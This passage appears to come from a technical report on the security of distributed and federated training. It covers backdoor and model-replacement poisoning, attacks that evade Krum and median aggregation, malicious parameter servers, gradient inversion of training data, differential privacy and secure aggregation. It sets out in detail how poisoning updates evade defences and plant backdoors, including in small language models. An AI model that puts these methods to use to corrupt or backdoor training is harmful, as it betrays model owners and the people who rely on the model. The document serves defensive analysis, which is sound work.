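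Attackers who took part repeatedly needed very few clients. Model replacement with 1% of the CIFAR-10 clients did as well as data poisoning with 20%. In the word task, model replacement reached an average backdoor accuracy of 50% with eight of the roughly 80,000 users. Data poisoning needed at least fifty times as many users to match this. The paper gives the number as 400 in its introduction and as 2.5% of users, or about 2,000, in its results.

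An update that is 100 times too large should be easy to spot if the server can see it. However, many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. An attacker who expects the server to inspect individual updates can also penalize unusual weights when training $X$, so that the result looks more like an honest model. Clipping, which shrinks every update above a set length, hindered the attack more. In rounds of 1,000 clients with clipping and added noise, the attack remained effective when the attacker controlled 5% of the clients. Settings strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

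*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practice, because it assumes a stronger attacker. That seems fair for a platform like the example, whose servers can inspect and clip each push. The assessment is less reassuring where secure aggregation hides individual updates and the protocol does not enforce a size limit.

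### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Robust aggregation rules limit how far a few workers can move the result. To compare them, suppose six honest workers send 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, with a mean of 1.0, and two attackers each send −15. The mean of all eight values is −3.

The median rule and the trimmed mean both handle each parameter separately. The median rule takes the middle value or, for an even number of values, the average of the middle two. Here the middle two of the eight values are 0.8 and 1.0, so the result is 0.9. For the trimmed mean, the operator chooses the number of attackers to allow for, $f$, and the server removes the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values before averaging the rest. With $f = 2$, it removes both attackers' values along with 1.2 and 1.4, and the remaining four average 0.85. Both rules need a majority of honest workers, so with eight workers they can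 handle at most three attackers.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates:

1. The server calculates the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the $n - f - 2$ nearest other updates. This sum is the update's score.
3. It uses the update with the lowest score and discards the others.

With $n = 8$ and $f = 2$, each score covers four neighbours. The update 1.1 has the lowest score, because its squared distances to 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.4 add up to 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.20. The two attackers' updates are identical, so the distance between them is zero, but the other three neighbours of each are honest and far away, so each attacker's score is about 746.

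The server ignores the most distant updates because otherwise two attackers could work together to get one of their updates chosen. Suppose one sends −27 and the other −3. The mean of all eight values is then −3, and the mean of a set of values always has the smallest total squared distance to them. A rule that counted all the distances would therefore choose the second attacker's −3. Under Krum, −3 has a score of about 59.5, and the server still chooses 1.1.

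Krum's guarantee requires $n > 2f + 2$, so with eight workers $f$ can be at most 2. At least $n - 2f - 2$ of the neighbours that the server counts for any update are honest. This minimum is 2 with two attackers but 0 with three, so three attackers' updates alone could determine a score. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a modified version that works for any $f$ below $n/2$, which would allow three attackers out of eight.

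The proof also requires accurate gradients from honest workers. For $n = 8$ and $f = 2$, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the true gradient to be at least 6.3 times as long as the typical error in an honest worker's estimate. Larger batches reduce this error, but near the end of training the true gradient becomes short and the condition fails. The proof therefore shows only that training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat.

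Krum takes more computation than the mean because it compares every pair of updates, and the number of pairs grows from 28 with eight workers to 4,950 with 100. On the example platform, each of the two parameter servers receives only half of every update, so the servers would have to add their partial distances together. Otherwise, they might choose different workers for the two halves of the model. The median and the trimmed mean avoid this problem because each server can apply them to its own parameters.

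### Attacks that stay within the honest spread

A robust rule's output can lie within the range of the honest gradients and still be a bad update. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest gradients, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two malicious ones, −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1, so the server moves the parameter in the wrong direction. Honest gradients often differ in sign like this when the true gradient is small compared with the noise.

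Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, developed an attack that exploits this disagreement. The attackers do the following for every parameter:

1. They compute honest values on their own workers and use them to estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across all workers.
2. They calculate how many honest workers would have to be further out than the attackers for the attackers' value to be the median. This number is $s = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - f$.
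3. They assume that honest values follow a normal distribution and find how many standard deviations $z$ from the mean they can go while probably leaving $s$ honest workers further out.
4. They all send the same value, $z\sigma$ away from $\mu$.

With 24 attackers among 50 workers, $s$ is 2. Two workers in 50 is 4%, and about 4% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so $z = 1.75$. The attackers don't need to see anyone else's data, but their estimates will be rough if they control only a few workers.

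On the example platform, with two attackers among eight workers, $s$ is 3 and $z$ is only about 0.32. The honest values above have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.3, so each attacker sends 0.9.

| Rule | Two attackers send −15 | Two attackers send 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3 | 0.975 |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean ($f = 2$) | 0.85 | 0.975 |
| Krum ($f = 2$) | 1.1 | 0.9 |

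Krum now selects a malicious update because the two identical values are close to each other and to the honest ones. An error of 0.1 in one parameter is harmless, but the attackers introduce a similar error in every parameter at every step, and the errors add up.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on small image classifiers with 51 workers. Their network reached 59.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack. They also tested Bulyan, which runs Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates and then takes their trimmed mean. In the first experiment below, about 20% of the workers were corrupt and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. In the second, 24% were corrupt and planted a backdoor that made the model misclassify any image with a bright square in one corner.

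| Rule | Relative fall in accuracy | Backdoor success | Accuracy on normal images with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% | 51.9% |

The mean performed best in both experiments because the honest majority diluted the attackers' small changes. It is still unsafe because a single extreme value, such as −15, can control the result. Baruch and colleagues note that an attacker who did not know the server's rule could use one worker for the crude attack and the rest for the subtle one.

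Bouaziz and colleagues later repeated the attack with false gradients against Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several of the best-scoring updates. They set it to tolerate 10% malicious gradients. With 5% malicious gradients, accuracy was 63% when the attacker tried to reverse the average gradient, but 15% when the attacker kept the false gradients within the spread of the honest workers' gradients.

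Krum also performed badly against the backdoors of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Because Krum uses a single update, the attacker doesn't need to scale up the malicious update and can simply submit a backdoored model close to the current one. The median protected against model replacement, but it reduced word-prediction accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even when nobody attacked. The clients in these experiments had very different data, which makes honest updates differ more than they would in a cluster with shuffled data.

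In a cluster run by one firm, a robust aggregation rule is most useful against isolated faults, such as one GPU that returns huge values. It can also contain a crude attack by an intruder who controls one or two workers. It does not help if the intruder compromises a majority of the workers, for example through a training library that all eight share.

### Newer defences and tests on language models

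Recent robust aggregation methods still depend on agreement among honest workers. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) notes that for most leading rules, the guaranteed limit on error depends on the largest deviation among honest updates. An attacker therefore has more room to introduce error when honest workers disagree more. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a rule with strong limits on this error and a running time that grows only slightly faster than the size of its input. The paper reports that the rule neutralised many existing poisoning attacks, with little loss of accuracy when there was no attack. The rule's running time makes robust aggregation more practical for large models, but success against existing attacks is weaker evidence that the rule would withstand a new attack designed for it.

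The older rules still work reasonably well in simpler settings. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) tests the median and the trimmed mean on a basic classification model when 10% or 20% of the machines are Byzantine. In one of the attacks, those machines send their true gradient multiplied by −5, which is much easier to resist than updates that stay within the spread of honest ones. Both rules kept the errors bounded, but training converged more slowly and ended further from the ideal result, particularly when each machine had little data.

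*FedSurrogate* (2026) proposes repairing suspicious updates instead of discarding them. When the server flags a client as malicious, it replaces the layers most likely to contain a backdoor with the same layers from the most similar trusted client. The remaining layers stay in the average, so the model keeps some of what the flagged client learned. The method depends on flagging the right clients, since a backdoor from a wrongly trusted client would enter the average and could also be copied into another client's update.

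Researchers have begun to test Byzantine attacks on language models, though at a small scale. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) uses versions of Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 with about 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters. The models sort news articles into four topics and questions into ten. Damage is easy to measure in classification, but in text generation a backdoor might affect only a few rare prompts. The experiment starts from pretrained models, so it does not cover attacks during pretraining on a large cluster.

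*Vision Paper* (2026) identifies a harder problem in post-training, when developers adjust a language model to people's preferences. A community that sincerely distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who submits medical misinformation could produce indistinguishable gradients. Krum and the median would then either keep both or reject both, and the paper states that no existing method solves this. It suggests comparing updates with those of a few trusted clients, which would make attacks harder but also let those clients decide which views are acceptable.

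Robust rules are also hard to apply in practice on large language-model clusters. They need each worker's individual gradients, but most of these clusters use all-reduce, which sums the gradients as it transfers them. Workers could instead send each slice of their gradients to a different worker, which would calculate the median for that slice and return it to the group. For eight workers, this moves the same amount of data as a ring all-reduce, about 1.75 times the size of the gradient per worker. But each worker would then fully control the result for its own slice, so the group would need another way to check it.

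### Workers that stall

A worker can also do damage by sending its update late or not at all, because a synchronous step can't finish until every worker has sent its update. If seven workers finish in 2 seconds and the eighth takes 20, every step takes 20 seconds. The job runs ten times slower, and seven machines are idle most of the time.

Deliberate stalling is hard to distinguish from an accident. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) lists ordinary faults, including crashes, missing responses and responses that come too early or too late. An attacker can imitate all of them. Delays are also common in large clusters. If each worker independently has a 0.1% chance of being late at a given step, the chance that at least one is late is 0.8% with eight workers and 63% with 1,000.

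The simplest response is to set a time limit and continue without the missing worker. In Blanchard and colleagues' model, a missing gradient counts as zero. If the other seven workers send 1, the mean falls to 0.875 and the step is slightly too short. The server can avoid this by dividing by the number of gradients it received. A time limit only restricts the damage. With a limit of 5 seconds, a malicious worker can still answer after 4.9 seconds every time and make each step about two and a half times as long.

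Dang and colleagues point out that slow and missing participants can bias the aggregation as well as delay it, because their data no longer contribute. Dropping workers can also weaken robust aggregation. Suppose that two of the eight workers are malicious and the attacker also delays two honest ones past the time limit. Only six updates remain, and Krum's condition then allows for only one malicious worker.

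Backup workers are another solution. The operator runs ten workers, and the server uses the first eight updates to arrive. Up to two workers can then stall without delaying the step, but the platform needs 25% more machines. A malicious worker can respond very quickly because it does not have to compute a real gradient. Two malicious workers that always respond first would supply a quarter of the accepted updates, although they are only a fifth of the workers.

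Asynchronous training doesn't wait for a stalled worker, so the platform loses only that worker's contribution. However, Krum and the median compare several updates computed at the same weights, so a server that applies each update immediately can't use them. It could collect late and recent updates into groups, but honest workers would then appear to disagree because their updates differ in age. A fast attacker could also send more updates than anyone else unless the server limited each worker's rate. Blanchard and colleagues left open how to tolerate asynchrony and Byzantine workers together.

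An ordinary all-reduce supports only the first of these solutions, and with more disruption than a parameter server. Every worker in the group must contribute before the operation can finish, so one stalled worker stops them all. The others have to detect the delay, abandon the operation, form a new group and repeat the step. A spare machine can replace the stalled worker in the new group, but the workers cannot use just the first eight of ten gradients, because a ring's membership is fixed while it runs. Asynchronous updates do not work either, because every worker must take part in the same sum. Operators can reduce how often a stalled worker holds up the others by letting workers train separately for many steps and average their weights in the background.

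A worker can also slow training even if it always responds promptly. Bouaziz and colleagues found that when 20% of the training images were poisoned, a model using Adam took 34 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy, compared with four without an attack. Its best accuracy also fell from 67.1% to 61.2%. A time limit on responses would not catch this attack, so the operator would have to monitor the model's progress as well as response times.

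## The parameter server: altering the model and reading the updates

The aggregation rules described so far run on the parameter server, so they offer no protection against an intruder who controls it. Unlike a malicious worker, which has to calculate how far it can pull the average, this intruder can ignore the average. In the example with workers A, B and C, the server received gradients of −2, −6 and −1 and moved $w$ from 1 to 1.3. An intruder controlling the server could discard all three gradients and set $w$ to any other value.

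### What an attacker gains from the server

An intruder on the server can replace the weights with a model trained elsewhere, including one with a backdoor. Unlike the malicious client described by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, this intruder does not need to send an oversized update that might reveal the attack.

The server can also leave out chosen updates. If it ignores B, it averages the other two gradients to get −1.5, and $w$ moves only to 1.15. The server has not altered any gradient, and in the logs B looks like a slow worker that missed the deadline. If B were the only hospital treating a rare disease, the finished model would probably perform badly on patients with that disease.

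A malicious server can also send different models to different workers. For example, it could give seven workers the real weights and the eighth a version designed to make its update more revealing. The eighth worker could detect this only by comparing its weights with another worker's.

| Ability | One worker | One of two servers | Both servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read updates | Its own | Half of every update | All |
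| Change the weights | Through its own update | Any value in its half | Any value |
| Leave out other workers' updates | No | For its half | Yes |
| Send workers different weights | No | For its half | Yes |
| Copy the model | All of it, at every step | Its half | All of it |

In the example platform, an attacker who wants to steal the weights would do better to break into one of the eight workers than into a parameter server, because each worker pulls the whole model at every step and a server holds only half of it. This is an exception to Shen and colleagues' argument that a breach of one client yields one or two portions of the data, while a breach of the server may yield the entire dataset or model.

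An intruder needs to control only one server to sabotage the model. The layers depend on one another, so random values in half of the weights would ruin the whole model. The intruder could probably also plant a backdoor by adjusting only the half it controls. How much it could learn from half of each update depends on which layers that half contains.

### Replicated servers

When two servers each hold half of the model, both must be honest. Another approach is to give every server a complete copy and let the workers reject copies that look wrong. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, built a system of this kind called LiuBei. It needs at least $3f+1$ servers to tolerate $f$ Byzantine ones, and at least $2f+1$ workers to tolerate $f$ Byzantine workers. The example platform would need four servers to withstand one bad one, and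 could have up to three bad workers among its eight. Most steps go as follows:

1. Every server collects the gradients of all the workers, combines them with a robust rule and updates its own copy of the model.
2. Meanwhile, each worker applies its own gradient to its current copy, which gives it a rough estimate of the next model.
3. Each worker pulls a model from one server, choosing a different server each time, and computes a gradient on it.
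4. The worker tests the model in two ways. It compares the change in its gradient with the change in the weights, and rejects a ratio that is unusually large by the standard of earlier steps. It also rejects a model that is too far from its own estimate.
5. If the model fails either test, the worker tries the next server. It never needs more than $f+1$ attempts.

The copies on honest servers slowly drift apart, so at least once every few hundred steps, the servers exchange their models and average the values closest to the median. The workers then pull a model from every server and combine them in the same way.

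El Mhamdi and colleagues tested LiuBei on small images with 20 workers and four servers, one of them malicious. The malicious server reversed the sign of the weights, set 10% of them to zero, replaced them with random numbers, or multiplied them all by 1.035. Some of the altered models passed one of the two tests, but none passed both, and training reached the same accuracy as without an attack. In a separate run with only honest servers, workers wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of the models.

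LiuBei took about 24% longer to converge than TensorFlow, a widely used training framework, and lost about 5% in accuracy. El Mhamdi and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the robust rule for combining gradients. Each worker sends its complete gradient to four servers and pulls one model, which is two and a half times the usual traffic. The slowdown could be greater on a modern cluster, because the experiments ran on CPUs and communication takes up a larger share of the time when GPUs do the arithmetic.

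Malicious workers did more damage than the malicious server. Accuracy fell from 67% to around 40% when eight of the 20 workers used Baruch and colleagues' attack, which keeps malicious gradients within the spread of the honest ones. The honest gradients varied more than the proof for the robust aggregation rule allows.

LiuBei also assumes that every honest machine responds within a known time, so an attacker who can delay an honest server can make it appear to have crashed. An earlier system, GuanYu, does not make this assumption, but it needs five servers to tolerate one bad server, and LiuBei processed updates about 70% faster than GuanYu.

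Replication protects the model from tampering but exposes the updates to more machines. The operator of any one of the four servers can read every update in full, whereas a server operator in the example platform can read only half of each update. The scheme also depends on the servers failing independently. If one administrator's password opens all four, an intruder who steals it controls them all.

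### What all-reduce removes and what it leaves

In an all-reduce, each worker computes the new model itself, so nobody can simply overwrite it for the others. After each step, all the copies should be identical, and workers can check this with little overhead by comparing short fingerprints of their weights. The check would not reveal a false gradient that went into everyone's average. The worker that writes the checkpoint can still alter the model for the others, as a parameter server can, because after an interruption they all load whatever it saved.

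In the usual ring all-reduce algorithm, a single worker sees less of its neighbour's gradient than *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) suggests. The paper warns that all-reduce makes leaks worse because any worker in a ring could steal its neighbours' data. With eight workers, each divides its gradient into eight slices, sends one slice to the next worker unmixed, and adds the other seven to partial sums. The next worker therefore sees an eighth of its neighbour's gradient unmixed and the rest only in combination with other gradients.

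Two workers who conspire can learn much more than one alone. If they sit on either side of a third worker, one knows what the third worker received and the other knows what it sent. They can subtract the first from the second, slice by slice, to obtain the third worker's complete update.

### Recovering an example from a linear layer

Anyone who can read an update may be able to reconstruct the training data behind it, an attack called gradient inversion. In the simplest case, this takes one division. A linear layer, also called a fully connected layer, computes each output $z_j$ from inputs $x_k$, weights $W_{jk}$ and a constant $b_j$ called the bias:

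$$z_j = \sum_k W_{jk}\,x_k + b_j$$

Write $\delta_j$ for the rate at which the loss changes with $z_j$. By the chain rule, the gradients for a single example are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{jk}} = \delta_j\,x_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_j} = \delta_j$$

Dividing the first by the second gives $x_k$, as long as $\delta_j$ is not zero.

Suppose the bank's model has two weights, both equal to 1, and a bias of 0. One customer record has inputs (3, 5) and target 10. The model predicts 8, so with the squared loss from the first section, $\delta = 8 - 10 = -2$. The worker sends weight gradients of −6 and −10 and a bias gradient of −2. The server divides each weight gradient by the bias gradient to get the inputs, 3 and 5. It can then compute the prediction, 8, and subtract $\delta$ to get the target, 10.

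Splitting the update between two servers would help only a little, even if one received the weight gradients and the other the bias gradient. The first server could still use the values −6 and −10 to work out that the inputs are in the ratio 3 to 5. If the input were a photograph, that server could recover everything except its overall brightness.

Averaging gradients over several examples hides the examples better. Suppose the batch also contains a second record with inputs (1, 2) and target 2, for which $\delta = 1$. The weight gradients then average −2.5 and −4, and the bias gradient averages −0.5. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives (5, 8), which matches neither record.

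Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues proved in *Inverting Gradients* (2020) that the division recovers the input to a linear layer anywhere in a network. That input is the original example if the layer comes first, but only processed features if it comes at the end, as in many image classifiers.

Language and recommendation models leak in a simpler way. Zhu and colleagues point out that a word's embedding has a non-zero gradient only if the word occurs in the batch. The server can therefore tell which words a worker's texts contain, though not their order. In Li and colleagues' design, workers request only the parameters they need, so the requests alone would reveal which words occur.

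### Searching for data that match the update

Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, where simple division does not work. Zhu and colleagues showed that an attacker can search for the data instead:

1. The attacker starts with a random input $x'$ and a random label $y'$.
2. It runs them through the current model and computes the gradient they produce.
3. It adjusts $x'$ and $y'$ to bring this gradient closer to the worker's real gradient $g$, and repeats:

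$$\min_{x',\,y'} \left\| \nabla_w L(x', y') - g \right\|^2$$

The search reproduced small photographs almost exactly, in batches of up to eight. It also recovered three sentences nearly word for word from a language model's gradients, within about 30 rounds of adjustment. However, the conditions favoured the attacker. The networks were untrained and had random weights, and for the image tests Zhu and colleagues had replaced a standard component with a smoother one because the search only works with smooth functions.

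Geiping and colleagues attacked trained networks without needing smoothness. Their search compares only the directions of the two gradients, because the lengths mainly reflect how well the model already fits the example. It also favours images in which neighbouring pixels are similar. It recovered recognisable photographs from a trained network with 152 layers, one image at a time, though it recovered almost nothing of some images.

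Most reconstructions from a batch of 100 small images were unrecognisable, but the paper shows five in which the object is still clear. A few successes are enough to harm the people whose records leak, and a client cannot easily predict which records those will be. Neither paper gives an overall success rate, since both mostly report how similar the reconstructions are to the originals.

### A server that alters the model

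In all the attacks so far, the server follows the protocol. If it can also change the model it sends out, it can again recover examples by simple division. Geiping and colleagues note that it could put a linear layer at the front of the network, which exposes single examples immediately. In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) extended this to large batches and obtained exact copies of users' data from the averaged gradients.

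Their method separates the examples before dividing. Suppose the server adds a layer whose first neuron switches on for images brighter than 0.4 and whose second switches on for images brighter than 0.6. It arranges the rest of the network so that both neurons affect the loss equally. An image with a brightness of 0.8 then contributes the same amount to both neurons' gradients, and subtracting one from the other removes it. Only images with a brightness between 0.4 and 0.6 remain:

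$$x = \frac{\nabla W_1 - \nabla W_2}{\nabla b_1 - \nabla b_2}$$

This gives an exact copy if only one image in the batch falls within that range. With $k$ equally likely ranges and a batch of $B$ images, the chance that a given image is alone in its range is $(1 - 1/k)^{B-1}$. For a batch of 100 images, this chance is 37% with 100 ranges and 91% with 1,000.

*SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, describes a related attack by Boenisch and colleagues in which the server adjusts the weights of an existing linear layer instead of adding a new one. The server uses data similar to the client's to set the weights so that each neuron responds to as few examples as possible. The attack works only on simple networks made of linear layers.

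Du and colleagues regard both attacks as impractical because clients could easily detect them. This is convincing for the extra layer, which would need about 150 million weights for 1,000 ranges and colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. But detection depends on somebody checking the model, and in many federated systems the server also supplies the training program. Geiping and colleagues describe a change that is much harder to spot, in which the server swaps two rows of the final layer. The client then trains towards the wrong label and sends a larger, more revealing gradient. *ARES* (2026) presents an attack for realistically large batches that leaves the architecture unchanged. A client could not catch it by comparing the list of layers with the expected one, and the weights are supposed to change every round.

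### How well inversion works in realistic settings

Later tests showed that a server that follows the protocol usually recovers much less than the early papers suggested. Du and colleagues found that the attacks worked on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, and only early in training. Even successful reconstructions often lacked the private details. In pictures of clocks, for example, the outline was visible but the time was wrong.

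Clients in federated learning often train for several steps before sending an update, which also makes the search harder. When Du and colleagues tested this with four or eight images, reconstructions became unrecognisable after two to four steps. Geiping and colleagues had found that even 100 steps made no difference, but they used a single image and a learning rate so low that the weights barely moved between steps. Du and colleagues' setting is closer to normal practice, in which a client trains on many batches.

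*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels. Going from one image to 64 would multiply the part of the limit that depends on batch size by eight. The proof assumes a search problem with a single valley, which is not true of real networks, and an attack could achieve a lower error than the limit. The experiments are more direct evidence, as reconstructions worsened when batch size and image resolution increased.

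The most thorough negative results come from *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025), which tested five modern image classifiers at full resolution. The attacker had a batch of one image and the correct label. Only Swin-T produced a reconstruction with recognisable structure, and the others gave faint colours or noise. The attack also failed against three object detectors when clients trained them in the normal way.

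Part of the difficulty comes from batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network using the mean and variance of the current batch. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* that earlier attacks were impractical when clients update these statistics, and designed one that still worked. Valadi and colleagues strengthened the attacker further. Clients usually return a running average that moves a tenth of the way towards each new batch's value, so the server can calculate the batch's own statistics. If it sent out a mean of 2.0 and received 2.1 after one batch, the batch mean was 10 × 2.1 − 9 × 2.0 = 3.0.

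Even this stronger attack depended on small details of the network's design. It recovered images from one version of an 18-layer network but failed on another that differed only in whether normalisation came before or after each convolution. To check that their search was not just too weak, Valadi and colleagues measured whether a step towards the true image improved the match more than random steps did. For the three detectors in normal training, a random step did better at 88% to 97% of the points tested, so a search starting from noise had almost nothing to guide it towards the true image.

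These results are reassuring about image models and servers that follow the protocol, but much less so about models trained on tables of customer or patient records. Such models often begin with a linear layer, where division recovers a single record exactly. Valadi and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to other kinds of data, and exclude attackers who have already trained on similar images. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that extend to large batches, to updates collected over several rounds and to language models, though Du and colleagues considered the threat to language models limited.

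Overestimating the risk can also be harmful. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the weights each provider shared might expose patient information through gradient inversion, and the project was not extended. The pilot used tabular data, so the negative results on images would not have settled whether the weights exposed patient information.

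### Larger batches and noise

Guo and colleagues recommend that clients use large batches, train for several steps before sending an update, and check every model they receive. The first two measures have few drawbacks for clients with plenty of data, but they do not help a clinic with a dozen records. A malicious server can also separate the examples in a large batch.

Clients can also blur their gradients. Zhu and colleagues measured what this does to a model that classifies images into 100 categories:

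| Change to the gradients | Accuracy | Does their attack still work? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | Yes |
| Random noise with variance 0.0001 | 75.6% | Yes |
| Random noise with variance 0.001 | 73.3% | Yes, with visible flaws |
| Random noise with variance 0.01 | 45.3% | No |
| Rounding to 16-bit numbers | 76.1% | Yes |
| Rounding to 8-bit integers | 53.7% | No |

Du and colleagues are more optimistic. In their more realistic settings, simple measures such as rounding stopped the best attacks with little loss of accuracy. Neither result rules out a better attack in the future.

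Differential privacy provides a guarantee that does not depend on the attack. It limits how much any single record can change the probability of what the server sees. A random procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two batches $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes $O$,

$$P[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\epsilon}\,P[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, unrelated to the $\delta_j$ above. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, a record can make any outcome at most about 1.65 times as likely, apart from that allowance.

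Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, describe how a worker can achieve this without trusting the server. The worker limits the length of each example's gradient to $G$, averages over its batch of $b$ examples, and adds normally distributed noise to every parameter. The standard deviation of the noise is

$$s = \frac{2G\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{b\,\epsilon}$$

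For $G = 1$, $b = 100$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, this gives $s \approx 0.19$. The worker adds noise of this scale to every parameter, so in a network with 2.7 million parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 318, while the gradient's length is at most 1. Averaging over eight workers reduces the noise to about 113. Noise from different steps partly cancels, so training can still progress, but much more slowly. Raising each worker's batch to 10,000 examples would reduce the averaged noise to about 1.1.

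The guarantee also weakens with every step. Under the simplest accounting, the values of $\epsilon$ add up, so 1,000 steps at 0.5 each total 500, which offers almost no protection. More refined methods give much smaller totals. The definition above also protects only individual records, and protecting everything a hospital contributes would take more noise.

The noise also makes honest workers' updates differ more from one another, which weakens robust aggregation. Guerraoui and colleagues showed that to keep the standard guarantee, either the batch size must grow with the square root of the number of parameters or the tolerated share of Byzantine workers must shrink accordingly. Going from 1 million to 100 million parameters would require batches ten times as large.

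### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates, without adding noise to it. TU Berlin's *The Threat Model for Federated Aggregation* names Bonawitz and colleagues' 2017 protocol as the standard one. It assumes that the server follows the protocol but may pool what it sees with a limited number of clients.

Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose A, B and C again have gradients of −2, −6 and −1. A and B share the mask 41, A and C share 17, and B and C share 68. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 99 stands for −1.

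| Client | Gradient | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | +41 +17 | 56 |
| B | −6 | −41 +68 | 21 |
| C | −1 | −17 −68 | 14 |

The server adds 56, 21 and 14 to get 91, which stands for −9, the correct sum. Every mask value from 0 to 99 is equally likely, so 56 on its own gives the server no information about A's gradient. In practice, an update has millions of numbers, so each pair of clients agrees on a short secret key from which both generate masks as long as the update. They can agree on the key by exchanging public keys through the server, which cannot work out the secret key from them.

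If C loses its connection before sending, the masks no longer cancel. The server has 56 + 21 = 77, but the sum of A's and B's gradients is −8. To prepare for this, each client splits its secret key into shares at the start and distributes them. In this example, the shares held by any two clients are enough to rebuild the key. A and B give the server their shares of C's key, and the server uses the key to recompute 17 and 68. It subtracts both from 77 and gets −8.

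This creates a new danger, because C's message may only be late. If 14 then arrives, the server can add the 17 and 68 it now knows to get 99, or −1, which is C's gradient. Each client therefore adds a private mask and distributes shares of that too. With private masks of 12, 25 and 30, the clients send 68, 46 and 44. The remaining clients reveal shares of the key of any client that dropped out and shares of the private mask of any client whose message arrived, but never both for the same client. If C drops out, the server calculates 68 + 46 − 12 − 25 − 17 − 68 = −8. If C's 44 arrives later, the private mask of 30 still hides its gradient.

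A server could try to obtain both secrets by telling some clients that C has dropped out and others that it has not. The version of the protocol that covers malicious servers adds a round in which the clients sign a common list of who is still taking part.

The sum itself can reveal too much when few clients remain. After C drops out, A can work out the sum of −8 from the change in the weights and subtract its own −2 to get B's gradient. Operators therefore need to cancel a round if too few clients remain. Masking also takes more work as the number of clients grows: three clients need three pairs of masks, eight need 28, and 1,000 need 499,500.

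A malicious server has other ways around the protocol. It could fill a group of eight with seven fake clients, whose updates it can subtract from the sum. It could also send A the real model and everyone else a model whose neurons never switch on. The others' gradients for the inner layers would then be zero, leaving only A's in the sum. Fowl and colleagues' method can also work on the sum, because eight clients with 100 images each form a batch of 800. With 1,000 ranges, an image would still be alone in its range 45% of the time, although the server would not know whose it was. To prevent these attacks, clients need to verify who else is taking part and that everyone has received the same legitimate model, or the server needs to run on trusted hardware.

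Clients can combine secure aggregation with differential privacy and add less noise than differential privacy alone would require. If the server sees each update, every client must add noise with standard deviation $s$. If it sees only the sum of eight updates, the total noise must reach $s$, so each client adds only $s/\sqrt{8}$. The noise in the average is then about 2.8 times smaller, or about 32 times smaller with 1,000 clients. If clients drop out, their noise is missing from the sum, and clients that conspire with the server can subtract theirs, so the others have to add somewhat more to allow for both.

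## Messages between nodes: authentication, encryption and deserialisation

The attackers described so far controlled a worker or a server. An attacker who controls neither may still be able to reach the network between them, and could then read or change updates, or join the job under a worker's name. This section follows a job through its start-up to show how far the training software prevents these attacks.

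### How the nodes find one another

Suppose the example platform runs on PyTorch, a machine learning framework. Its eight workers and two parameter servers start as ten processes that do not know each other's addresses, so they first need a meeting point, or rendezvous. In the default method, which PyTorch's *distributed.md* describes for version 2.9.1, each process reads four settings: the address and port of the process hosting the meeting point, the total number of processes, and its own number, called its rank. The ranks run from 0 to 9, and the process with rank 0 is the host. The processes can also meet through a file on a shared disk.

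The processes in a training job exchange connection details through a key-value store, a shared table that any process can write to and the others can read. The network version is called TCPStore. Once all the processes have joined, they form a process group and can exchange data. Until then they wait, so one missing process holds up the whole job.

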